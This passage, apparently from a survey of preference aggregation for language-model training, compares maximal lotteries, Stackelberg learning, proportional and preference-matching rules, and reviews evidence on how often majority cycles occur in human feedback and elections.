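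This is reassuring about errors in the size of a majority, but less so about close contests, where a small error can reverse the majority. In the same population, 55 per cent prefer C to A. If a preference model estimates this share at 60 per cent, the lottery changes to 27 per cent for A, 18 for B and 55 for C. If it estimates the share at 49 per cent, A appears to be the Condorcet winner and gets a probability of 100 per cent instead of 30. Cycles often contain a narrow majority, and the outcome then depends heavily on the preference model's accuracy near 50 per cent.

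### Letting one policy answer the other

In NLHF, the players choose their responses without seeing each other's. Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning from human feedback, in which one policy, the Leader, responds first. The other, the Follower, reads that response and tries to give one that people prefer to it.

Randomising no longer helps the Leader, because the Follower sees the Leader's response before replying. In the uneven cycle, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. Since 45 per cent of people prefer A to C, 20 per cent prefer B to A, and 35 per cent prefer C to B, the Leader always gives A if there is no KL penalty. The Leader thus breaks a cycle by choosing the response whose worst defeat is smallest. In a perfectly even cycle, all three responses are equally good for the Leader.

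Pásztor and colleagues see the Follower as a way to serve individual users, who can ask for another answer if they dislike the first. Suppose Ana uses a chatbot trained on an even cycle, and its first answer is random. If it draws every answer from the maximal lottery, she has a 56 per cent chance of seeing her favourite within two attempts and 70 per cent within three. With the Follower, these figures rise to 67 and 100 per cent, because it moves round the cycle without repeating an answer. A chatbot that only avoided repeats would do just as well in this example, so the Follower's advantage depends on whether it also writes better answers in practice.

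Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with RLHF, Nash-MD and their own method, which trains a Leader to write drafts and a Follower to revise them. They compared the results using a preference model fitted to HelpSteer2. Nash-MD beat RLHF by 61 to 39, and the Leader was level with Nash-MD. The Follower beat Nash-MD by 59 to 41 and the Leader's drafts by about 60 to 40. When the Nash-MD model was asked to improve its own drafts, the revisions won only 49 per cent of the time. This suggests that the gain came from training a model to revise, not just from giving it a second turn.

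In a larger test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the Follower improved on the original model on one benchmark but did worse on another. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers and the scoring corrects for length, the original model won 9 per cent of comparisons, the Leader 35 per cent and the Follower 45 per cent. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the original model scored 67 per cent, the Leader 72 per cent and the Follower 62 per cent. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the Follower's longer prompt, which includes the previous answer, may be responsible for its lower score.

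### Counting bad defeats more heavily

A policy that usually wins but occasionally gives a terrible answer can have the same average win rate as one that never does. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each response's average win rate with a risk measure, a formula from finance that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, the measure could average only the comparisons in which the response does worst.

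When bad outcomes count for more, one player's gain need not equal the other's loss, so the developer might have to train two separate models, which could have made training much more expensive. Horwitz and colleagues prove that one model is still enough. Their proof relies on the fact that, for many risk measures, adding a constant to every outcome changes the measured value by the same constant. They report that their models' overall win rate did not fall significantly and that the models did better on safety, including on kinds of harm excluded from training.

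The new equilibrium is generally not a maximal lottery, though. At the extreme, only the worst comparison counts, so each response has a fixed score regardless of how often the opponent gives each reply. In the uneven cycle, those scores are 0.45 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.35 for C, and a policy with a weak KL penalty would nearly always give A, as the Leader does. A policy trained to avoid bad defeats therefore loses the guarantee that no other policy beats it on average. The risk measure also counts a defeat as bad when most people prefer the other response, so it can still miss harm to a small minority. Horwitz and colleagues' framework allows the measure to be applied across groups of people as well, which would address this.

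### Learning from a population's own computers

Online IPO (identity preference optimisation), the method that did well on summaries, reaches the same equilibrium as NLHF by a different calculation. For each pair of responses, it takes the amount by which training has changed the log-odds between them and subtracts 1/τ times the difference between their win rates against some opponent. The loss is the square of the result. When the loss is zero for every pair, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(win rate/τ).

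The same loss can lead towards a maximal lottery or towards the Borda count, depending on the opponent. If the opponent is the current policy, as in Online IPO, a loss of zero gives exactly the NLHF equilibrium. The offline version draws its comparisons from a fixed dataset, and Holliday and colleagues show that it multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential of the Borda score. A developer who reuses old comparisons to save money is therefore likely to end up with the Borda count.

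*EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) uses the online loss to let many people train one model together. It relies on evolution strategies, in which each computer tries a slightly altered copy of the model and reports a single number for how well it did. The shared model then moves towards the alterations that scored best. Ordinary training is hard to run across a population because it has to pass large blocks of data between computers. Sending only one number per computer could let people contribute their own preferences and computing power.

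If that number only records whether a response won or lost, the method again leads to the Borda count, so Lamerton and colleagues use the Online IPO loss instead. This loss did better than the win-or-lose number in three small experiments, on cyclic preferences, an added option and longer sequences. The experiments don't show how the method would work for a real population. Unless the organisers limit each person's contribution, people with more computers could have more votes, and the maximal lottery would then give their preferences extra weight.

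### Where trained models miss the equilibrium

Holliday and colleagues found that NLHF can lower a response's probability after someone ranks it higher. They also tested whether training reaches the equilibrium the theory predicts, using CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 preference profiles. Each profile covers four responses and about 17 people on average. For three base models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo), they used each model's own probabilities for the four responses as the reference policy and calculated the equilibrium with τ = 0.01. They kept the profiles where the equilibrium differed noticeably from the reference policy, which left between 215 and 279 per model. For each of these profiles, they used Nash-MD to train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights.

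The trained models' probabilities were usually close to the predicted ones, but sometimes very far off. In some of the worst cases, people strongly favoured a response that the base model almost never gave. The theory predicted that the trained model would give this response with probability near one, but training moved the probability to another response that had been more likely at the start.

Limited sampling may explain these cases. With τ = 0.01, an expected margin of 0.6 multiplies a response's reference probability by about 10¹³, so in theory a popular response can overcome a tiny starting probability. But Nash-MD learns from responses the model produces. A response that starts at 10⁻¹⁵ will almost never appear in 300 training steps, so training can't reward it. This is probably why the forced colour samples were useful in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment.

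Holliday and colleagues could not remove the problem by changing the settings. More exploration and larger steps often made the match worse, and runs of 1,000 steps took much more compute without consistently fixing the largest errors. The adapters are an unlikely cause, because DPO matched its own theoretical prediction almost perfectly on the same dataset. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the popular response is always present in its training data.

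The mismatch weakens the argument from voting theory. A developer might choose Nash-MD because maximal lotteries always elect Condorcet winners, but that guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which the trained model may not match. Holliday and colleagues raise this concern, which deserves some weight because Maura-Rivero is an author of both papers. A developer can reduce the risk by adding strong responses from other sources to the comparisons, or by first training the base model to produce them.

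Training on many prompts at once may widen the gap between a model's probabilities and the predicted ones. When Holliday and colleagues trained a single DPO adapter on 154 profiles, its probabilities moved further from the predictions for individual profiles, because what the model learned from one prompt affected its answers to others. They did not repeat this test with Nash-MD. A real chatbot has to learn from many thousands of prompts, and for most of them nobody can calculate the maximal lottery to check the result.

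## The case for sharing probability among groups

Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer response X to response Y, and the other 49 per cent prefer Y. X is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always gives X, and almost half the population never gets the response it prefers. If two people in every hundred switched to Y, Y would get all the probability instead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF without a KL penalty behaves the same way. It argues that each response's probability should reflect how many people rank it first, so that X gets about 51 per cent and Y about 49.

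A KL penalty makes the outcome less extreme but doesn't make it proportional. If the reference policy gives X and Y equal probability and τ = 0.01, NLHF gives X a probability of 73 per cent. With the same settings and a 60 to 40 majority for X, it gives X more than 99.9 per cent.

### Minorities under a maximal lottery

One argument for NLHF is that it preserves diverse preferences. Shi and colleagues claim more cautiously that NLHF mixes several responses when there is no Condorcet winner, and so preserves diversity "at least partially". But if there is a Condorcet winner, NLHF always produces it, and the other responses a minority may prefer get no probability. This happens whenever more than half of people share a favourite. Shi and colleagues also note that NLHF always produces a single response if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because the response with the highest score then beats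 all the others.

Even in a cycle, the lottery's probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. In the earlier population, 45 per cent share Ana's ranking, 35 per cent share Bob's and 20 per cent share Carla's:

| | People who rank it first | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 10% |
| C | 35% | 60% |

People like Carla get half their share, while people like Bob get far more than theirs. In the earlier example with 100 delegates, the ten who ranked proposal D first got no share. A maximal lottery mixes responses so that no rival can beat the mix, and a minority benefits only if including its favourite helps achieve this.

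### Following one randomly drawn person

The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of one randomly drawn person. Despite the name, everyone has the same chance of being drawn. Each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first, so the rule gives 51 and 49 per cent in the opening example and matches the middle column of the table. The rule also gives nobody a reason to name a false favourite, a property that Allan Gibbard studied in 1977.

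To train a model this way, a developer has to know people's favourites, which pairwise comparisons may not reveal. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair is tied in both populations, so the comparisons look identical, even though half of the first population ranks A first and nobody in the second does. Kim and colleagues explain that no method using only the pairwise shares can reproduce random dictatorship.

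Opposite rankings also limit what a method based on pairwise shares can guarantee. If two halves of the population rank n responses in opposite orders, every pair is tied, no matter which response one half ranks first. To guarantee every group a fraction α of its share, the method must therefore give every response a probability of at least α/2. The n probabilities add up to one, so α cannot exceed 2/n. With 20 responses, the method can guarantee every group at most a tenth of its share.

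Developers can avoid this problem by asking annotators for their favourites. Full rankings, which OpenAI's published procedure collects, already include them. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural assumptions, collecting just two comparisons from each annotator instead of one can identify the mix of preferences in a population. A developer who has only pooled comparisons has less information.

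### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

Kim and colleagues found that pooled comparisons still limit how large each group can be. Anyone who ranks a response y first also prefers it to every alternative. The group that ranks y first therefore cannot be larger than u(y), the smallest share of people who prefer y in any one comparison.

In the population from the table, 80 per cent prefer A to B and 45 per cent prefer A to C, so u(A) is 45 per cent. By the same calculation, u(B) is 20 per cent and u(C) is 35 per cent. These limits add up to 100 per cent, so every group must be as large as its limit allows. In this case, the comparisons are enough to determine the true shares.

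The limits usually add up to more than one. Kim and colleagues then divide probability in proportion to them:

π(y) = u(y)/S, where S is the sum of u over all the responses.

Since u(y) is at least as large as the group that ranks y first, each group gets at least 1/S of its share. A developer can calculate S from the comparisons, so they know the guarantee in advance. When three responses tie in every comparison, each limit u(y) is one half and S is 1.5. Each response then gets one third, and every group gets at least two-thirds of its share, which is the most any method could guarantee in this case.

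Kim and colleagues prove that their rule has four properties:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in somebody's ranking never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: the policy favours a response that everyone prefers to another. Here the other response gets no probability, because its limit is zero.
- Population-proportional alignment: every group gets at least some positive fraction of its share.
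- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its lower rankings can make its favourite certain only if it is the whole population.

The last two are new. Random dictatorship satisfies both perfectly, while the Borda count and maximal lotteries violate both. In the opening example, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner gives Y's supporters no share of the probability, so no such rule can satisfy proportional alignment.

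The protection against manipulation varies between populations. If a group makes up a share w of the population and its favourite has limit u, misreporting cannot raise the favourite's probability above u/(u + 1 − w), because the limits of the other responses always add up to at least 1 − w. For the 35 per cent who share Bob's ranking, this cap is 35 per cent, so they cannot gain anything by misreporting. The bound that holds for every population is weaker, at (1 + w)/2, which is 55 per cent for a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

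A more practical weakness is that near-duplicates of one answer can lower the probability of another. Suppose the model also generates X′, a near-duplicate of X, and both camps split evenly on which is better. The limits are then 50 per cent for X, 50 for X′ and 49 for Y, so Y's probability falls from 49 per cent to 33. Under random dictatorship, X and X′ would share 51 per cent and Y would keep 49.

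For developers who want to give majorities more weight, Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable version that makes each probability proportional to u(y) · exp(c · u(y)). Setting c = 0 gives the original rule, while c = 100 gives X 88 per cent of the probability in the opening example. As c grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit. Only a Condorcet winner can have a limit above one half, so if there is a Condorcet winner, the policy concentrates on it. In the population from the table, the policy would concentrate on A, the same response the Leader chose in Stackelberg learning.

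### What proportionality costs in practice

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons and trained RLHF, NLHF and their own method on them. They also tested language models based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One test asked about favourite colours and used 1,000 simulated people. Two others used ordinary prompts and groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles, with GPT-4.1 making the comparisons.

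The last column of the table shows what fraction of its share the worst-served group received, where 1 is perfectly proportional. Win rates are measured against a random film in the first test and against the original model in the others.

| Test | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional | 60% | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 77% | 0 |
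| Colours | Proportional | 62% | 0.09 |
| Colours | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 76% | 0.14 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional | 84% | 0.50 |
| Style | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |

In the film results, the proportional policy protects every group but lowers the win rate by 18 points, because a high win rate comes from concentrating on films that most people like. When one group misreported its preferences, it gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but less than 0.1 under the proportional method with c = 1.

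Kim and colleagues call their limits on group size a "meaningfully tight" estimate, but this overstates how tight they are. The average limit was 19 per cent, while the average share of first choices among 20 films is 5 per cent. The limits for the 20 films therefore add up to about 3.8, which guarantees each group only about a quarter of its share. The worst-served group did better than that, but a developer who had only the comparisons could not have known it.

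The language-model results are weaker. In the colour test, the worst-served group received only 9 per cent of its share. On ordinary prompts, the method helped with style but made almost no difference to expertise, and DPO did not exclude minorities completely. Kim and colleagues blame noise from GPT-4.1, which also sorted the trained models' answers into groups. The tests used no human annotators. Kim and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence.

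Few people would pick the same favourite out of thousands of possible answers, so grouping people by first choice is useful only after somebody has sorted the answers into kinds. Whether a developer sorts them by style or by political outlook will change which minorities are protected.

### Preference matching

Another way to avoid giving a narrow majority everything is to turn people's average scores directly into probabilities. According to Shi and colleagues, Jiancong Xiao and others proposed this target, called preference matching, in 2024. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and response y has score r(y), the target is

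π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)), summing over all responses z.

With two responses, the target reproduces the split in the population, so X gets 51 per cent and Y 49. Now suppose there are three responses, and two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and 80 per cent prefer A to C. The target gives A 57 per cent, B 29 and C 14, whereas a maximal lottery always selects A.

A slightly modified version of RLHF can reach this target. Shi and colleagues proved that no smooth payoff allows a preference game without a penalty to do the same.

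The proof assumes that when response i meets a different response j, its payoff is f(p_i/p_j), where p_i and p_j are the target probabilities of the two responses and f is a smooth function. When a response meets itself, the payoff is a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on the number of responses. The payoff uses the ratio because, in the Bradley–Terry model, it determines the share of people who prefer i to j. The target must also be the only equilibrium, since otherwise training might end at a different one.

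If the target is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same total t against every response j:

C · p_j + Σ p_i · f(p_i/p_j) = t, summing over all i other than j.

Now move a little probability between two responses. The totals against all the other responses must change by equal amounts, which restricts f to the form

f(x) = a · log x + b + d/x.

Putting this back into the equation leaves two terms that vary with j. One is −a · log p_j, so a must be zero. The other is p_j multiplied by C − b + d(n − 1), where n is the number of responses. This multiplier is zero for every n only if d = 0 and C = b. The payoff is then the same for every pair of responses, so every policy is an equilibrium, not just the target.

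Shi and colleagues note that a suitable game does exist if the payoff may depend on n. This helps little with a language model, which has too many possible responses to count. Adding a penalty is easier. With the penalty, if the payoff is the log-odds of winning, the reference policy is uniform, τ = 1 and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the only equilibrium is exactly π*. The theorem therefore rules out a particular design, but developers can still reach the target by other means.

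Preference matching relies on Bradley–Terry scores, which is a more serious limitation for disputed questions. Shi and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to extend the method to preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which include every cycle.

### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also avoid choosing a single target. One common approach is to sort annotators into groups, by demographics or by patterns in their answers, and train a reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no sorting. Four of them published it in 2025. It fits a small set of weighted reward models that together reproduce the split in the population's choices. If 60 per cent of people prefer one response to another, reward models with about 60 per cent of the total weight should give that response the higher score.

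Such a set can represent a cycle, which no single reward model can do. Three equally weighted reward models, one each for Ana's, Bob's and Carla's rankings, reproduce all three two-to-one majorities. Each model is consistent, and the differences between them still show the disagreement.

Matching the pairwise shares doesn't prove that the groups are real, though. The two tied populations in the random dictatorship example produce the same shares, so a pair of reward models that copies either population fits the data perfectly. If the chatbot picks one model from the pair at random and gives that model's favourite, the pair copying the first population never produces B, and the pair copying the second never produces A. The method might also find three camps in an even cycle that comes from like-minded people answering at random.

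Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use the models after training. The chatbot could show several answers side by side, combine them into a consensus statement, or use the model that best fits what the user says they want. It could also pick a model at random for each answer, which would keep its answers varied over repeated use. They suggest this would be especially valuable in creative work. People may welcome variety when they want ideas for a story, but probably not when they have a medical question.

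### Personalisation

Personalisation takes the same idea further by giving every user their own target. In an even cycle, a random response matches Ana's first choice only a third of the time, but a chatbot tailored to her preferences can give her A every time. Bob and Carla can have their favourites too, so no vote is necessary.

Training a separate model for each user would take far more data than most people provide. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers instead describe each user by a few numbers, such as the weights the user gives to a set of shared reward models. Developers estimate these numbers from a handful of the user's choices and use them to adjust a common model.

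Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and some researchers want to limit it. Personalisation also ignores anyone else the answer affects, as Baum's example of the self-driving car showed. A new user has no history, so the developer still needs a default policy that combines other people's preferences.

### When everyone has the same second choice

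Proportional rules look worst when people could agree on a compromise. Suppose three equal groups have the favourites A, B and C, and everyone's second choice is a fourth response, D:

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | D | D | D |
| Third | B | C | A |
| Fourth | C | A | B |

In the start-up example, D might be a short answer that gives a tentative recommendation and mentions the main risk. It beats each of the others by two to one, so the maximal lottery always chooses it. Random dictatorship never chooses D because nobody ranks it first, so each person has a two-in-three chance of getting a response they like less than D.

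Kim and colleagues' rule does better here. D has a limit of two-thirds and the others have limits of one third, so D gets 40 per cent and A, B and C get 20 per cent each. But the rule gives D a high probability because many people might rank it first, not because D is a compromise. Three equal groups with the rankings D, A, B, C; D, B, C, A; and C, A, B, D would produce the same comparisons, and two-thirds of those people would rank D first. With better information about first choices, the rule would give D less in the original population. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of proportionality ignores lower rankings, which they leave to future work.

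Each group also has a reason to hide its support for the compromise. If A's supporters falsely rank D last, A's probability rises from 20 to 25 per cent and D's falls from 40 to 25.

Defenders of proportional rules can reply that a shared second choice such as D isn't always a good one. Suppose each person's favourite is worth 1 to them, D is worth 0.9, and their third and fourth choices are worth nothing. D is much better than random dictatorship, which gives everyone an expected utility of one third. But if D is worth only 0.2, everyone is better off with random dictatorship. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a maximal lottery chooses D in both.

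A developer who knew these utilities could treat random dictatorship as a fallback. The chatbot would give the compromise only if every group preferred it to a random draw from the groups' favourites. This would select D when it is worth 0.9 and keep the draw when it is worth 0.2. In the opening example, Y's supporters would refuse to give X more than 51 per cent. But a single group could veto a compromise that almost everyone wanted.

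### Maximal lottery-lotteries

Using the strength of people's preferences can also improve a majority rule. Garrabrant's (2022) *Voting Theory Introduction* began a series of posts that proposes one way to do this, the maximal lottery-lottery. A lottery-lottery is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries over responses. *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, a later post in the series, compares two lottery-lotteries by drawing one lottery from each and asking which a random person would prefer, based on expected utility. A lottery-lottery is maximal if, against any rival, people prefer its draw at least as often as they prefer the rival's. The chatbot would draw a lottery from the maximal lottery-lottery and then draw a response from that lottery.

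When D is worth 0.2, an even lottery over A, B and C beats D unanimously. But a coin flip between A and B beats the even lottery, because two of the three groups gain. Every lottery loses to another one that makes two groups better off at the expense of the third. The solution is again to randomise, this time over lotteries.

For this example, one solution draws a lottery at random so that the probabilities of A, B and C always add up to one and each is uniformly distributed between zero and two-thirds. A group that gets an expected utility of v from a rival lottery prefers the rival to the drawn lottery with probability at most 1.5v. The three groups' expected utilities add up to at most one, so a random person prefers the rival at most half the time. Overall, the chatbot gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives D. If D is worth 0.9, the maximal lottery-lottery always gives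 D, because no lottery offers more than 0.9 to two groups at once.

The proposal therefore handles the shared second choice well, but it doesn't protect minorities. In the opening example, the 51 per cent always prefer whichever lottery gives X the higher probability, so X still gets all of the probability.

Garrabrant conjectured that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. If people choose from a finite list of lotteries, the minimax argument for ordinary maximal lotteries proves this. But there are infinitely many lotteries over even two responses, and a tiny change in a lottery can reverse somebody's preference. The usual extension of the minimax theorem to infinite sets doesn't allow such jumps.

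One commenter on the post withdrew a proposed proof after finding counterexamples to a key step. Another proved existence for a weaker definition, under which a response that everybody prefers need only be chosen half the time. A third showed that a slightly weaker claim would follow from another unproved conjecture. A later post by Lorxus, *geometrically maximal lottery lotteries exist*, changes the definition to one that amounts to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of people's utilities. Lorxus agreed with a commenter that this doesn't settle the original question, which still appears to be open.

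The gap matters little in practice, because a developer can restrict the choice to lotteries whose probabilities are, say, whole percentages. Garrabrant calculated solutions for three voters and three candidates on a coarser and a finer grid, and the candidates' overall chances differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between the two. Getting the utilities is harder, because annotators would have to choose between options such as D for certain and a coin flip between A and B, and ordinary feedback datasets don't include those questions.

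## How often cycles arise in human feedback

The choice between training targets matters most when majorities form a cycle. If there are no cycles or ties, one response beats all the others, and a maximal lottery picks it. Mathematical models put the chance of a cycle anywhere from zero to almost one, depending on how much people's rankings have in common. In public elections, about one contest in a hundred has no Condorcet winner. When panels of five designers ranked AI-generated images, about one prompt in nine produced a cycle, but the panels were too small to show how many of those cycles exist in the wider population.

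### If every ranking is equally likely

In the simplest model, each person picks a ranking at random, and all rankings are equally likely. Three people can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18. As the number of people grows, it rises to 8.8 per cent. Adding responses has a much larger effect. For a large group, the chances are:

| Responses | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
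|---|---|
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 49% |

A cycle can also form among weaker responses while another response beats them all, so with four or more responses, cycles are more common than the table suggests.

If three people rank enough responses at random, a majority cycle is almost certain. Suppose they rank 300 responses, which we divide into 100 separate groups of three. Each group has a 17 in 18 chance of avoiding a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that all 100 avoid one is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

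Another common model treats every way of dividing the population among the possible rankings as equally likely, so lopsided populations occur as well as evenly divided ones. For three options and a large population, *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the chance of a cycle as 1/16. Liu and colleagues simulated the same model and found cycles about 6 per cent of the time.

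When many people rank at random, every contest ends close to a tie, and close contests make cycles more likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that a Condorcet winner is even less likely in elections where every contest is almost tied. With three options, the eight possible majority patterns are then about equally likely. Two of them are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is about 25 per cent.

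### Many responses and few labellers

In a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues use the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. It gives each response y a positive weight λ(y). A person fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the responses are A, with weight 3, and B and C, with weight 1 each, a person ranks A first 60 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the Luce model reduces to the model in which every ranking is equally likely.

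They assume that each labeller draws a ranking independently and that all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits. With at least three labellers and n responses, the chance of a cycle is then at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on n. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. With m labellers, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it is of the order

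n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of labellers, rounded up. For three labellers this is 1/√n, so 100 times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. For five labellers it is n^(−2/3). Lisa Sauermann had found the same rate in 2022 for an odd number of labellers and equally likely rankings.

A rough argument explains the result for three labellers. A response is the Condorcet winner only if no other response is above it in two of the three rankings. If k of the n responses are above it in each ranking, two of these three sets will usually overlap once k² exceeds n. The winner therefore has to be in roughly the top √n places of all three rankings. Each response has a chance of about (1/√n)³ of meeting this condition. Since any of the n responses could be the winner, the chance that a winner exists is about n × n^(−3/2), or 1/√n.

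Even a very popular response will lose to some rival if there are enough of them. Suppose one response has ten times the weight of every other. Each person prefers it to a given rival with probability 10/11, but a majority of a three-person panel will still favour the rival about 2.3 per cent of the time. With 1,000 rivals, about 23 will beat it on average.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will probably fail to capture human preferences, but the cycles in their theorem exist only because the panel is small. In the Luce model, the chance that a person ranks y above z is λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(z)), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ as the score. If we ask enough people, the majority will favour the response with the higher weight in every comparison, so there will be no cycle. A reward model could then capture the population's preferences perfectly.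 The theorem therefore warns against relying on majority votes in small panels, but it doesn't show that large populations have cyclic preferences.

Real responses probably differ from the model in two ways that suggest cycles are rarer than the theorem implies. A person who likes one response usually likes a near-duplicate too, but the Luce model can place the two far apart. Language models also produce some responses that almost everyone rejects, which the limits on the weights exclude. However, the model has no groups with distinct tastes, like the people who share Ana's, Bob's or Carla's rankings, and such groups can produce a cycle that remains however many people we ask. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by proving that a Condorcet winner still becomes unlikely if a minority of labellers have arbitrary rankings.

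### Preferences along one line or several

At the opposite extreme, an odd number of people never produce a cycle if their preferences fit along a single line, such as response length. This is Duncan Black's theorem, mentioned earlier as a way around Arrow's.

To see why, take any three responses and let B be the one of middle length. Nobody ranks B last, so anyone who prefers A to B must rank them A, B, C. If a majority prefers A to B, the same majority prefers A to C. This rules out the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The same argument with A and C swapped rules out the opposite cycle.

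The guarantee no longer holds when people care about two features, such as length and frankness. Suppose three people's ideal responses form a triangle on a chart of the two features, and each person prefers whatever is closer to their ideal. If a response is not on the line through two people's ideals, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both of them. No response can be on all three lines, so for any response, two of the three people prefer some other response.

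Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a series of such majority votes can lead from any point on the chart to any other, even to one that all three people like less than the starting point. In general, this happens unless some point is a median in every direction.

McKelvey's theorem assumes that every combination of features is available, so a handful of sampled responses may contain no cycle. A population may also be balanced enough to avoid cycles. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) cites a 1967 result by Charles Plott that cycles cannot occur if people's ideals lie symmetrically around a centre, because the option closer to the centre then wins every contest. Its simulations drew voters from a normal distribution, which has this symmetry. Cycles became rarer as the number of voters grew, and with ten candidates they virtually disappeared at 10,000 voters. But a chatbot's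 users may not be distributed so symmetrically, especially if they form distinct groups like Ana's, Bob's and Carla's.

### Elections and online polls

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of ranked votes for Condorcet winners:

| Votes | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 0 |
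| Internet polls | 22,309 | 26% |

Both American cycles included one close head-to-head result. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah just above Arab had swapped the two, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the margins were 557, 299 and 46 votes.

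The internet polls come from a free online voting service. Those with a Condorcet winner had an average of nine options and 33 voters. If a large group ranked nine options at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about 45 per cent of the time, so the 26 per cent of these polls without one suggests only moderate agreement. That 26 per cent also includes polls with no winner because of a tie, which is common when few people vote.

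The collection in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) includes sports results as well as votes, and 86 per cent of its contests have a Condorcet winner. In another 8 per cent, some option is unbeaten but ties with at least one other. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option loses to at least one other, so there must be a cycle. For rankings of cities, the share with no unbeaten option is 35 per cent.

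Feedback on language models probably has more in common with the internet polls than with public elections. The American elections had about 70,000 voters and five candidates on average. A developer has far fewer annotators per prompt, and a model can generate as many responses as the developer wants. Political parties also help voters place candidates along a familiar line, but there is no such line for chatbot responses.

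### Small panels judging AI images

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) counts cycles in people's judgements of AI-generated images rather than text. Two panels of five professional designers compared images from four generators on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. Every designer compared all six pairs of images for a prompt, and Zhu and colleagues converted these choices into a ranking.

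The designers' majorities formed a cycle in 84 of the 720 cases. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew five people and four items from three larger datasets:

| What people ranked | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Films | 15% |
| AI-generated graphic designs | 12% |
| Sushi | 11% |
| Photo-style AI images | 6% |
| Random rankings | 21% |

The cycle rates in the table include cycles among responses that all lose to a Condorcet winner. Such cycles make up about a third of the cycles in random rankings, so the share of prompts with no Condorcet winner is probably lower than these rates.

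Zhu and colleagues argue that factions with conflicting tastes would raise the rate of cycles above 21 per cent, while a weak shared ranking with individual variation would lower it. No criterion had a rate above 21 per cent, so they conclude that the designers did not form factions. This conclusion is too strong, because only four of the nine rates were significantly below the random rate, and factions don't always produce cycles. If three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A, the larger faction wins every contest, so there is no cycle.

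The panels were also too small for us to learn much about designers in general. About 47 per cent of the contests ended three to two, so a single change of mind would have reversed the result. Many of the cycles might disappear if more designers ranked the same images.

### Telling real cycles from apparent ones

Small panels can also miss real cycles. In the earlier population, 45 per cent of people share Ana's ranking, 35 per cent share Bob's and 20 per cent share Carla's. A random panel of 17 people from this population shows the cycle only 56 per cent of the time. In most of the other cases, more than half the panel shares Ana's ranking, so A looks like the Condorcet winner. A panel of 1,000 would miss the cycle only about once in a thousand.

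Cycles can also come from people who contradict themselves. Someone who answers three comparisons between three responses at random has a one in four chance of giving cyclic answers. Even someone with a clear ranking who picks their preferred response three times out of four gives cyclic answers 19 per cent of the time. Asking people for a full ranking prevents these contradictions, but an unsure person might still give a different ranking the next day. In simulations, *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* found that adding random errors to people's votes often created a majority cycle where there had been none. Asking the same people again would show how much of the disagreement comes from such errors.

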